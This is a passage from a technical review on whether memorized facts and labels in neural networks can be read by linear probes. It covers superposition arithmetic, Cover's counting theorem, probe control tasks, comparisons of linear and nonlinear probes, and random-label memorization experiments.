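Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied this kind of failure on synthetic data by withholding certain combinations of features from training and then testing on them. With up to 500 features, linear probes were right 83% of the time. Sparse coding, which solves for a small set of active features separately for each input, reached 92%, and about 97% when given the true directions. A probe can do well in training by relying on features that usually occur with its target feature, but that correlation no longer holds in the new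 combinations.

The gap nearly disappeared on hidden states from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Across eight text-classification tasks, sparse coding averaged 95.8% and linear probes 95.6%. However, these tests didn't withhold any combinations. They also covered only generalizing features, such as people's occupations and the sentiment of product reviews, so they don't show how either method would do on memorized facts.

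### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a model with 4,096 dimensions has a million on-off features with random directions, and each direction serves as its own probe. The overlap between two directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. When one feature is active, its probe reads 1 and the others read close to zero, with small errors from these overlaps. The largest of a million errors is about √(2 ln 1,000,000) ≈ 5.3 standard deviations, so the highest false reading is about 0.08. With k active features, the errors grow by a factor of √k.

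| Active features | Standard deviation of false readings | Largest false reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

With 100 active features, the readings of the active features also scatter around 1, and the lowest is typically about 0.6. No threshold can then separate active features from inactive ones. A threshold of 0.5 would select nearly all 100 active features and about 700 inactive ones. Vompa's formula guarantees errors below 0.5, with 99% probability, for up to 26 active features. The random construction that Garg and colleagues use guarantees the same accuracy for every possible combination of up to only 4 active features.

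Reading one feature is much easier than reading a million at once. With 100 active features, a single reading falls on the wrong side of 0.5 only 0.07% of the time, so if half of the test texts contain the feature, its probe is right in more than 99.9% of cases. With 1,000 active features, it would still be right about 84% of the time. Detection is harder in ordinary text, where the average feature in this example is active in only one text out of 10,000. With 100 active features per text, the probe would then raise about seven false alarms for every correct detection.

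How readable a feature appears depends heavily on the measure. A bound in *Feature Superposition* implies that, for uncorrelated features with equal variance, no linear decoder can explain more than d/m of their variance on average, which is 0.4% in this example. This holds even when only one feature is active at a time and a threshold identifies it perfectly. A feature that is almost always off has so little variance that even slight interference swamps it. So researchers who measure a probe by variance explained could conclude that a rare feature is unreadable even though a linear classifier would detect it easily.

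### The cost for memorized items

In these theorems, the resources needed to make a feature linearly readable depend mainly on how many features are active together. The theorems make no assumptions about how the network learned the feature. Applying them to memorized facts is an inference that none of these papers tests.

Some features identify individual athletes, such as "is Michael Jordan". A name normally refers to one person, so at most one of these features is active at a time. Adding a million of them to the million features in the example raises the number of active features by at most one, and the larger total raises the highest false reading by less than 3%. Doubling the number of *active* features would raise it by 41%. Rare features also cause less interference, because a feature interferes only while it is active. Mutually exclusive memorized items are therefore among the easiest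 things to make linearly readable.

Making an entity's attributes linearly readable causes more interference when the entity has many of them. If a network responds to "Michael Jordan" by writing his sport, team, position, college and birthplace into the same hidden state, each attribute interferes with the probes for the others. But generalizing features have this problem too, because the language, topic, tone and grammar of a passage are all active together. They interfere with probes for each other and for memorized items.

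Premise 2 is therefore right that making features linearly readable takes room in the hidden state, but it takes little when few features are active together. Premise 3's claim that there are too many memorized items is weak, because the room needed grows only with the logarithm of their number. Its claim about usefulness may still hold. *Feature Superposition* describes a simplified model by Scherlis and colleagues in which a network divides its dimensions among features of different importance. The most important features get their own dimensions, the least important get none, and those in between can share if they are active rarely enough. For example, a feature that takes the values +1 and −1 equally often and is otherwise 0 can share if it is active less than a third of the time. This supports the idea that unimportant items may get no room in the hidden state. It doesn't support premise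 4, because the model has no nonlinear code those items could move to.

Making a feature linearly readable takes weights as well as dimensions. The network needs weights to write each item's direction into the hidden state, and their capacity is limited. Garg and colleagues add that each neuron in the next layer is in effect one linear probe. A layer with a few thousand neurons can't read a million features one by one, even if all of them are linearly readable.

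### When the hidden state is not a sum of fixed directions

The quadratic dimension requirement depends on the assumption that h = Az. In *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) study classifiers that assign several labels to one input, and they allow any hidden state for each combination of labels. Then 2k + 1 dimensions (201 for k = 100) are enough for linear thresholds to read every set of up to k active labels, no matter how many labels exist.

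The construction places the labels at evenly spaced points around a circle and builds the probes from sines and cosines. The scores then form a wavy curve around the circle, and the hidden state determines its shape. With 2k + 1 dimensions, the network can make the curve positive at any k labels and negative at the rest.

The drawback is that with many labels, neighbouring points get almost the same score, so a little noise can change the answer. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many dimensions a safety margin requires. The paper studies search engines that rank documents by dot products, but the same mathematics applies if the query is the hidden state and the documents are probes. All vectors have length 1, and every active item must outscore every inactive one by at least 2γ. Hidden states for different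 sets of active items must then be at least 2γ apart, and d dimensions can hold only a limited number of such points. With k of m items active, the minimum number of dimensions is roughly k ln(m/k) + k, divided by ln(1 + 1/γ).

For a million items with 100 active and a gap of 0.2, the formula gives a minimum of 425 dimensions. The true requirement is probably several times higher. For 100 items with two active, the formula gives 4 dimensions, but Weller and colleagues needed more than 18 even when they optimized all the vectors directly for the task.

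Garg and colleagues leave open how far nonlinear representation can reduce what linear access requires. Vompa tested one version of this in simulations with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, adjusting the strengths of the active features in advance to offset the interference they would cause. This made the active features easier to pick out with the same linear probes. Writing features into the hidden state nonlinearly can thus make them *more* linearly readable, a possibility missing from premise 4.

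It is not yet clear how closely real models follow h = Az. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume it and test what follows. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a list of directions and rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. If a model has a fixed set of directions, longer lists should keep many of the directions in shorter ones. In two models that convert texts to vectors, about 70% of the directions in a list of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five longer lists, the longest with about 131,000. This supports linear representation, but their theory allows a nonlinear decoder, so the result doesn't establish linear access. The theory also predicts that short lists recover the most common features first, so a rarely mentioned fact would be among the last to appear as lists get longer.

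### Whether later layers force features to be linear

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the transformer's architecture makes linear features necessary. Attention and the output layer read hidden states through fixed matrices. The paper's theorem states that any feature the model reads through such a matrix must occupy the same subspace, or set of directions, in every context.

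The theorem assumes most of its conclusion, because it applies only to "communicable" features, and a feature counts as communicable only if a linear readout recovers its value in every context. The argument rests mainly on the observation about architecture, which is sound for the final hidden state, where the model selects its answer by comparing dot products.

Models use the same output matrix to produce memorized answers, so the observation applies to them too. When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", its final hidden state has a higher dot product with the vector for "basketball" than with the one for "tennis". The difference between those two vectors is a ready-made linear probe for telling the two answers apart, and it works whether the model memorized the answer or inferred it.

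Saurez and colleagues tested some facts that a model has to memorize. They took the hidden states for the names of five countries, subtracted their average, and used the results as probes on phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, a language model from Meta, the best attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) identified the right country 83% of the time, with no training on the phrases. Choosing the best head after seeing the results inflates this figure somewhat, but guessing would be right only about 20% of the time.

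The argument is weaker for earlier layers. An MLP also reads the hidden state through a matrix, but its neurons can together extract a property that no linear probe can. In the opening section's example, two entries, x and y, are each 1 or −1, and the property holds when they are equal. One neuron can compute ReLU(x + y) and another ReLU(−x − y). Their outputs sum to 2 when the property holds and 0 when it fails. A later layer can therefore use a feature that isn't linearly readable, though it needs an extra neuron. Attention's matrices can also copy such a feature to another token without making it linearly readable. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not cover features that work through nonlinear steps, such as attention's choice of which tokens to copy from.

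They also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a form of clock arithmetic, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The model solved about 95% of unseen problems, but a linear probe on its hidden states got only about 20% right. With different random starting weights, the model sometimes arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded in exactly those runs. Without a linear output layer, training only sometimes made the answers linearly readable. The answers the probe missed still came from a rule that worked on new problems, so an answer can be hard to read linearly without being memorized.

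## What a probe's success or failure shows

A linear probe can fail on an answer the model worked out by a rule, as it did on division modulo 97. It can also succeed on an answer the model never produced, because the probe learned the answer during its own training. What a result means depends on how researchers train the probe and what they test it on.

### Training and testing a probe

Suppose researchers want a probe for whether an athlete plays basketball. They run the model on many athletes' names and save one hidden state for each, from a layer and token they choose, such as the last token of the name. They label each state yes or no. They then train the probe, commonly with logistic regression, which adjusts the probe's weights to fit its scores to the labels as closely as possible. Training usually includes a penalty for large weights, called regularization, to help keep the probe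 from relying on chance patterns in the training set. Finally, they test the probe on hidden states they held back.

Some papers report the share of answers the probe gets right. Others report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen yes case above a randomly chosen no case. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

Other tests need no training. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) contrast trained classifiers with "behavioral" probes, which use the model as it is. If a model fills the gap in "Barack Obama was born in ___" with "Honolulu", it has learned where Obama was born. Another method, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer. This readout is linear but needs no fitting, because the matrix is already part of the model.

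### How many labels a linear classifier can fit

In 1965 Thomas Cover published a formula for the number of ways of labelling N points yes or no that a linear classifier in d dimensions can reproduce without error:

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

The classifier's threshold is zero, and the points must be in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. Cover and Efron state that the classifier can fit exactly C(N, d) of the 2^N possible labellings of N points in d dimensions. With three points in two dimensions, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 labellings.

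If N is no larger than d, the formula gives 2^N, so the classifier can fit every labelling. If N is twice d, the classifier can fit exactly half of them. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of 4,096 points and half of all labellings of 8,192. The fraction it can fit falls sharply around 8,192 points. An approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of lecture notes, gives 98% for 8,000 points and about 1% for 8,400.

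A probe that gets the sports of 4,000 athletes right in training therefore shows nothing about the model, since it could have fitted sports assigned by coin flip just as well. A perfect fit becomes informative with many more facts. For 10,000 points, a linear classifier can fit fewer than one labelling in 10^70. If a probe fitted 10,000 yes-or-no facts that can't be guessed from the names, the model must have arranged its hidden states according to the answers. But few datasets contain that many facts of one kind, so researchers normally rely on held-out items.

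### Control tasks

Testing a probe on held-out sentences does not rule out memorization if the same words or people also appear in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can gain from such memorization. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. In their control task, each distinct word is randomly assigned one of 45 tags and keeps it in every sentence. The tag is unrelated to the word's grammar, so a probe can predict it only by identifying the word and using the tag memorized in training. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

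| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP is hardly better than the linear probe at predicting real tags but much better at memorizing random ones. Even the linear probe memorized enough random tags to be right 71% of the time. A probe trained on some sentences about LeBron James and tested on others could likewise learn to match his name to his label, even if the model had stored nothing about his sport. To prevent this, researchers have to test the probe on athletes who weren't in its training data.

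Selectivity depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on real tags than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), whose prompt-based probe reached 74% on random tags, similarly argues that hidden states can help with a control task, so the accuracy may not be due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is "a pure memorizer", which makes the task a poor match for real language. That objection matters less for memorized facts, because an arbitrary assignment of sports to athletes has the same form as a control task, except that the language model was trained on the true assignment but not the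 random one.

Newer controls often target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by reading only the position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position and trains a control probe on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. Researchers could similarly shuffle sports among athletes whose names end in the same token, to check that a probe reads more than a clue in the name.

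### Facts with no others of their kind

Testing a probe on held-out athletes works because many athletes share an attribute, the sport they play. The probe learns what the hidden states of some basketball players have in common, and the test shows whether the hidden states of other basketball players have it too.

It does not work for capitals, because each country has its own. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, trained MLP probes with one output for every token in the model's vocabulary. The probes learned from 80% of the words or countries in a task and had to answer for the rest. Nadaf counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the ten with the highest scores, and scored the model's output matrix in the same way. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, the two methods gave opposite results:

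| Task | Output matrix | MLP probe on unseen items |
|---|---|---|
| Category of a thing | 56% | 93% |
| Capital of a country | 93% | 0% |

Many things share a category, so the probe could learn the categories from other examples, but it had no examples of the capitals it was supposed to name. It also scored 0% on plurals, although the output matrix scored 80%. English plurals mostly follow a rule, so the zeros come from the design of the test, not from how the model stores memorized facts.

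One way around the problem is to train a probe on the model's hidden states to tell true statements from false ones, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome". The probe is trained across many subjects and then applied to a new fact. Every fact has the same two possible labels, so even an isolated one can be tested. But success shows only that the model registers an answer as correct when the answer is in its input. The answer may not have been readable beforehand, just as a person may recognize a name they couldn't recall. Guessing is also right half the time on a single statement, so the test needs many wrong alternatives for each fact.

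Researchers can test a single fact with the model's output matrix by comparing its score for "Paris" with its scores for other capitals. They don't train a probe, so the result can't come from a probe memorizing the answer. But the matrix reads only the directions the model uses to choose its next token, so a fact could be linearly readable along other directions and still fail this test. Training a probe on one fact doesn't solve the problem, because a probe trained to separate sentences about France from sentences about other countries becomes a detector for France, whatever the model has stored about Paris. Training a useful probe requires many comparable facts, which researchers can invent, for instance by training a model on synthetic biographies.

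### The gap between nonlinear and linear probes

To test whether hidden states contain information that isn't linearly readable, researchers train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same states, then subtract the linear probe's accuracy from the nonlinear probe's on the same test items. A large gap suggests that the states contain information that the linear probe misses.

But a powerful probe may compute the answer itself. In the opening section's example of a property that holds when two entries are equal, a nonlinear probe can compare the entries even if the model never does. Hewitt and Liang note that if a hidden state preserves the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. With memorized facts, the probe could learn which sport each athlete plays, as long as the hidden state identifies the athlete. A probe with 1,000 neurons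 and a 4,096-entry input has about four million weights, enough to store the sports of many thousands of athletes. Testing on athletes left out of the probe's training rules this out, because the probe has no stored answers for them.

The choice of linear readout also matters. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) defines the "probe gap" as an MLP's accuracy minus that of the output matrix. In the small model Gemma-2-2B, the MLP reached 100% on geography prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", while the output matrix reached 28%. The MLP had trained on 80% of the 564 prompts, but the output matrix had no training on the task. The 72-point gap therefore combines the benefits of nonlinearity and training, and only a trained linear probe could separate them. Billa acknowledges that the output matrix measures alignment with one particular projection, not linear decodability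 in general.

Two studies from 2026 compared trained linear and more complex probes on whether an answer is factually correct. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) used three models with seven or eight billion weights and datasets of paired correct and incorrect texts. Regularized logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952, and none of the twelve more elaborate alternatives did better. Most of the signal was a shift in the average hidden state between correct and incorrect texts. A probe that used only the direction of this shift reached 0.834, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. Another linear method, which also accounts for correlations between entries of the hidden state and for error in estimating them, reached 0.920. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent advantage of complex probes comes from the difficulty of estimating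 these correlations, which a better-fitted linear probe can overcome.

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues, November 2026) found that MLP probes outperformed linear ones. Bhandari and colleagues had three models with two to three billion weights answer trivia questions, then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probes had to predict whether that word was right. MLPs reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.76, 0.05 to 0.10 above the best linear probe for each model. Poor estimates of correlations can't explain this gap, because the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of examples and correcting the estimates made almost no difference.

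Their labels may explain the MLPs' advantage, however. Suppose the hidden state has one direction for "the answer is correct" and another for "the added word is True". The label is then yes when both hold or neither does, a pattern that no linear probe can detect. An MLP would do better even if correctness itself were perfectly linear. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their MLPs may be combining the two features this way. The design prevents a probe from scoring well by using an answer's length or style, but it also makes the comparison weak evidence that models encode correctness nonlinearly.

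Results were mixed on PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known people and things. The MLP did best in two of the three models. In the third, Qwen2.5-3B, all three linear probes beat it, and the simplest, which used only the difference between the two averages, scored 0.67 against the MLP's 0.57.

### Choosing a family of nonlinear probes

If researchers can choose any nonlinear probe, they can usually find one that succeeds. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proposes two conditions to limit the choice. Under mild assumptions, if two models agree on the score of every possible next token, the final hidden states of one are an affine transformation of the other's, meaning a reversible linear map plus a constant shift. Because the models behave identically, the first condition is that any property a family of probes can read in one model should be readable by the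 same family in the other. The second condition keeps probes simple by requiring every probe in the family to be a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions.

Lee and Kondor prove that only polynomials up to some chosen degree meet both conditions. Linear probes have degree 1. Quadratic probes have degree 2, so they can also use the products of pairs of entries, which is enough to detect the equal-entries property. When Lee and Kondor hid two such entries in a 64-dimensional state, a linear probe got 50% right and a quadratic probe got 100%.

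A full quadratic probe can still memorize a great deal. For an input with 4,096 entries, it has about 8.4 million coefficients, and Cover's theorem implies that it could fit any labels on about that many points, provided the points are in general position once each product counts as a dimension. Lee and Kondor therefore favour a restricted version that multiplies two weighted sums of the entries and adds a linear term, which takes only about 12,000 coefficients. They tested it on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using 60 scores as input, from 30 linear probes applied to each of the two words. In three small models, the restricted probe reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.82 to 0.87 for the full quadratic probe and 0.73 to 0.76 for a linear probe.

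In this test, the subject and the verb came from different sentences, so the model had never processed them together and the probe must have worked out the agreement itself. Restricting the family of probes makes them easier to compare and limits what they can memorize, but it doesn't show which computations the model has already done. As Lee and Kondor point out, the argument from identical models holds exactly only for the final layer, while most probes read earlier ones.

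### Why a linear probe can fail

A linear probe that scores no better than chance has at least four possible explanations:

- The information is absent. The model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it in the weights without retrieving it for this prompt. A failed probe on a model after unlearning leaves both possibilities open.
- The information is present but nonlinear. This requires a gap between trained probes of both kinds on unseen items, and some reason to think that the nonlinear probe isn't computing the answer.
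- The researchers chose the wrong token or layer. In "Michael Jordan", the hidden state at "Michael" can't identify the man, because the model has not yet reached "Jordan". In Billa's tests, the output matrix got nothing right in the first 16 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, on any of five tasks, and began to succeed between layers 18 and 24.
- The probe had too few training examples. When Bhandari and colleagues increased the training set from 20,000 examples to 1.2 million, the best linear method closed 41% of its gap to the MLP in one model and 25% in another.

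Nadaf's results show how hard it is to tell these apart. The study tested 12 tasks in six models, or 72 combinations, and counted a task as readable if the right token was in the top ten at least 10% of the time. The task was readable with the output matrix in 61 cases. In one more it was readable after a simple rescaling of the hidden state, and in five only with an MLP, which also had to beat a control with shuffled labels. In the remaining five, no method worked. Yet in all ten cases in these last two groups, Nadaf could make the model perform the task by adding a fixed vector to the hidden state (steering). Nadaf concludes that some of the information is nonlinear and that some can't be read by any decoder in the study.

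Other explanations fit most of these cases. Nadaf didn't train an ordinary linear probe, so the five cases that only the MLP could read may be linear along directions that the output matrix doesn't use. In one of them, capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced the right answer 88% of the time, but the output matrix ranked it in the top ten only 6% of the time, even at the last layer. At that layer the output matrix gives the model's own prediction, so without steering the model rarely came close to naming the capital and may not have retrieved the fact at all.

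Of the five cases that no method could read, three are about the colours of objects. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could almost always get the right one in its top ten by ranking the common colours highest, whatever the object. The control probes scored 88% to 99% this way, which left the real probes little room to do better. The fourth case is synonyms, where, as with capitals, the MLP has to produce words it may never have seen as answers. The fifth is the first letter of a word in Llama-3.1-8B, where the MLP scored 33% and its control 31%.

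## Networks that store examples instead of features

It is hard to tell whether a language model's answer comes from memory or from a rule. Researchers who build their own training data can ensure that a network memorizes, either by providing too few examples for it to learn the underlying features or by attaching random labels that no rule could predict. They can then examine how the network represents what it memorized.

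### Data points in superposition

In 2023, Henighan and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress its inputs and reconstruct them. Each input x lists the strengths of 10,000 features. A feature has strength 0 with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random strength between 0 and 1, so a typical input has about ten active features. The experimenters rescale every input to length 1. The network then computes

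h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where the hidden state h has only two entries, b is a list of constants and x′ is the reconstruction. The columns of W are the feature directions.

A hidden state with two entries can't represent all 10,000 features, and what the network stores depends on the number of training examples, T. When T is small, the feature directions look disordered, but the hidden states of the training examples form a regular polygon with T corners. When T is large, the directions of five features form a pentagon, and the network mostly ignores the other 9,995. Henighan and colleagues describe the first arrangement as superposition of data points and the second as superposition of generalizing features.

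To follow the change from one to the other, they defined the dimensionality of a training example, which measures how much of the hidden space it has to itself:

D_i = ‖h_i‖² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²

Here h_i is the example's hidden state, ĥ_i is that vector rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all training examples, including example i. An example whose hidden state is at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. When the T hidden states form a regular polygon, the sum equals T/2 times ‖h_i‖², so each example has a dimensionality of 2/T, or 1/5 for ten examples. The networks with small training sets matched this value.

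The polygon began to break down at about 700 examples, and the pentagon appeared at about 5,000. In between, adding training data first raised the loss on new inputs and then lowered it. This double descent occurred even though the data contained no wrong labels. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the experiment, found the same three regimes but with boundaries near 100 and 20,000 examples. Neither he nor the original researchers could explain the difference.

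Jermyn also tested two explanations for when generalizing features appear. The first is that training's penalty on large weights rules out the polygon as the number of examples grows. For examples that share no features, perfect reconstruction requires hidden states of length 2.3 with ten examples and 22.5 with a hundred, and longer hidden states take larger weights. But changing the penalty didn't move the transition. The second explanation is that a network must be trained on a feature in several combinations before it can separate that feature from the rest. This fit the results much better. Networks trained on features of very different rarity all learned generalizing features once the dataset contained each feature roughly ten times. The pattern was less clear in networks with more than two hidden dimensions.

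When the network stores examples, a linear probe can pick out any single one, because the examples sit at the corners of a polygon and a straight line can always cut off one corner. The margin shrinks quickly as examples are added. If the corners lie at distance 1 from the centre and the probe points at one of them, that corner scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.81 with ten examples, or 0.998 with a hundred. A label that applies to an arbitrary half of the examples is much harder to read, since a line can only separate a run of neighbouring corners from the rest. With ten examples, a line can produce only 92 of the 1,024 possible labelings. The probe would also do badly on the original features. It might seem to detect a feature that occurs in only one training example by picking out that example, but it would fail on new inputs.

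When the network stores features, a linear probe can read any of the five features in the pentagon on new inputs, because neighbouring directions overlap by only 0.31 and rarely more than one of the five is active. The probe has little basis for distinguishing two training examples that contain the same one of these features. So whether the network stores features or examples, what it stores is linearly readable, and the ReLU acts only at readout.

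The network's design weakens this evidence against premise 4. The hidden state is always Wx, so training could not have produced a nonlinear code even if one had been better. The experiment does show that memorized examples and generalizing features can share one format. When Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples and repeated one of them five times, the network learned one direction for each of four generalizing features and one for the repeated example, which replaced the fifth feature.

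In later work, *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse a small network with a nonlinear hidden state, ReLU(Wᵀx). The network removes noise from its inputs, as diffusion models do when they generate images. They prove that if the network has at least as many neurons as training examples, and the examples point in sufficiently different directions, training has a solution in which each neuron's weights are a scaled copy of one example. Each example then activates only its own neuron. When data is plentiful, the weights instead capture the main ways in which similar examples vary, and an input activates many neurons moderately.

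The same contrast appeared in practice. When the network was trained on five photographs of faces, its weights were recognizable copies of them, while training on 10,000 produced general patterns. Large image generators, including Stable Diffusion, also had a few strongly active neurons on memorized images, and Zhang and colleagues used this to detect them. A linear probe can easily read a single active neuron, but the proof relies on having a neuron for every example, which a language model with millions of facts may not have. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) describes a similar shift in diffusion models trained on points from a circle. The model reproduces the training points when there are only two, but produces new points close to the circle when there are many.

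### Networks trained on random labels

Image classifiers can memorize random labels. This is a better test of premise 4, because many images share each label, as many athletes share a sport, and the network has several nonlinear layers in which to learn a code.

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, after randomly reassigning some of the labels. In one main experiment, they reassigned the labels of half the images. They trained without regularization until the networks fitted nearly every label, right or wrong. They could then group the same mislabeled images either by the random label the network had memorized or by the true class.

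For each grouping, they measured how well a linear classifier could separate the groups at every layer. Their measure, manifold capacity, is the largest number of groups per dimension that a linear classifier can typically separate when each group gets a random yes or no label. All images in a group get the same label, so capacity rises when the hidden states of a group lie close together. By Cover's theorem, completely arbitrary groups of 50 images have a capacity of 2/50 = 0.04.

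Early in training, the networks assigned many mislabeled images to their true classes, although training pushed them towards the random labels. The groups of images with the same random label still had a capacity near 0.04 at every layer. By the end of training, the late layers had changed. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the capacity of the random-label groups rose abruptly in the last convolutional layers, where the true classes of the mislabeled images also became harder to separate than they had been earlier in training. The early layers hardly changed and still grouped images by true class.

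The network had therefore made the memorized labels *more* linearly readable and the generalizing ones somewhat less so. A probe should find the memorized labels in a late layer but would miss them in an early one. This is probably because the network's output layer is linear, like a language model's.

Stephenson and colleagues also explain why the network learns the random labels last. At the start of training, an image affects the weights through how its activations differ from the average. Images of cats differ from the average in similar ways, so their effects add up, while images that share only a random label differ in unrelated ways, so their effects largely cancel. In VGG-16, they undid much of the memorization by resetting only the last convolutional layer to its weights from an earlier stage of training. The network then regained more than 90% of its best accuracy on new images.

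Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), however, found in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* that memorization often depends on about five neurons, spread over various layers and generally not in the final ones. They also used a training method that steers memorization into chosen neurons, and switching those neurons off cut accuracy on memorized examples from 100% to 3%. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), a study of language classifiers, attributes the lack of consensus on where memorization happens partly to differing definitions and experimental setups. The two findings about image classifiers don't necessarily conflict. Maini and colleagues looked for the neurons that recall depends on, while manifold capacity measures where the recalled label becomes linearly separable, which may be several layers later.

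Memorized labels differ from generalizing features in how they extend to new inputs. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same random labels for CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, they made confident predictions but disagreed with one another, whereas networks trained on true labels mostly agreed. A direction that represents a memorized label therefore has no consistent meaning outside the training set, and a probe for such labels can be tested only on other memorized images.

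Attri and Guth also found that networks needed fewer passes through the data when there were more images to memorize. By their fitted formula, reaching 95% accuracy on random labels takes about 59 passes through 3,125 images but only about 36 passes through 50,000. They conclude that networks don't memorize arbitrary associations independently of one another. But one would also expect this formula if training had a fixed start-up period of about 75,000 image presentations, whatever the size of the dataset. A start-up period of the same length fits true labels, random labels and images of random pixels, so the result may be weak evidence about how the associations are stored.

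### True classes behind memorized labels

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks retain much of their information about the true classes after memorizing random labels, even if memorization makes those classes harder to separate. They trained eight combinations of network and image dataset on partly shuffled labels, then built a probe for each layer from the same shuffled labels and tested how well it identified the true classes of new images.

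In one experiment, 80% of the training images of handwritten digits received a random label, which changed about 72% of all labels. The network got 34% of new digits right, while a probe on its later layers got over 80%. On a dataset of clothing images, the figures were 25% for the network and about 75% for the best probe. Excluding networks trained on entirely random labels, a probe on at least one layer beat the network in every case but one.

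A probe can learn the true classes from such bad labels because the errors are spread evenly. With ten classes, 28% of the images labeled "7" really are sevens, and each of the other digits makes up 8%. The average hidden state of images labeled "7" is then 0.8 times the overall average plus 0.2 times the average of the true sevens. The first part is the same for every label, so the differences between the label averages point in the same directions as the differences between the true class averages. This works in any layer that hasn't rearranged the images according to their memorized labels.

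The probe, MASC, is not linear. For each class it finds a subspace, a set of directions that accounts for 99% of the variation in the class's hidden states. It then chooses the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the new hidden state. If p₁ to p_k are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another that span the subspace, this is the class with the highest value of

(h · p₁)² + (h · p₂)² + … + (h · p_k)²

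The squares make the probe quadratic. It gives h and −h the same score, which a linear probe can do only when that score is zero.

If the true classes could be read only in this way, the simple hypothesis would be backwards, because the generalizing information would need a nonlinear probe while the network's own linear output layer would return the memorized labels. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) tested this by replacing each subspace with a single vector v, the main direction of the class's hidden states. The score is then h · v, which is linear. This probe often did better than the quadratic one, especially when most of the labels were wrong. The 2025 study had also tried five other probes, including nearest class mean, which is linear because the squared length of h is the same for every class and cancels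 when the classes are compared. Nearest class mean generally did best in the convolutional networks.

Logistic regression, the ordinary way to train a linear probe, usually did worse than the new linear probe when many labels were wrong. In most networks, its accuracy on at least one or two layers declined along with the network's own. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that logistic regression is trained to fit the wrong labels, while their probe only summarizes each class. A linear probe may therefore fail because of how researchers trained it, even when another linear probe would succeed.

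They also copied their probe's vectors into the network's output layer and set that layer's constant terms to zero. In most cases, this made the network much better at classifying new images without further training. The last hidden state of such a network therefore supports two linear readouts: the original output weights return the memorized labels of training images, and the replacement weights return the true classes of new ones.

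The main exception was ResNet-18, the most modern network they tested. In its early layers, which have 16,384 entries, the quadratic probe did substantially better than the linear one. This is weak evidence that the network encodes the true classes nonlinearly, because with many wrong labels, the quadratic probe on these layers was already more accurate before training than the network ever became. On the earliest layer, the probe's accuracy stayed roughly flat throughout training. An untrained layer preserves much of the image, so the probe was probably working out the class on its own instead of reading something the network had learned.

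### Rules and facts in one network

Memorization counts as damage in the random-label experiments, but in the Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues, described in the opening section, the network must both apply the secret vector's rule to new inputs and recall the labels set by coin flips, which make up a fraction ε of the total. Farné and colleagues calculate both error rates in the limit where the number of examples and the number of input dimensions d grow in proportion.

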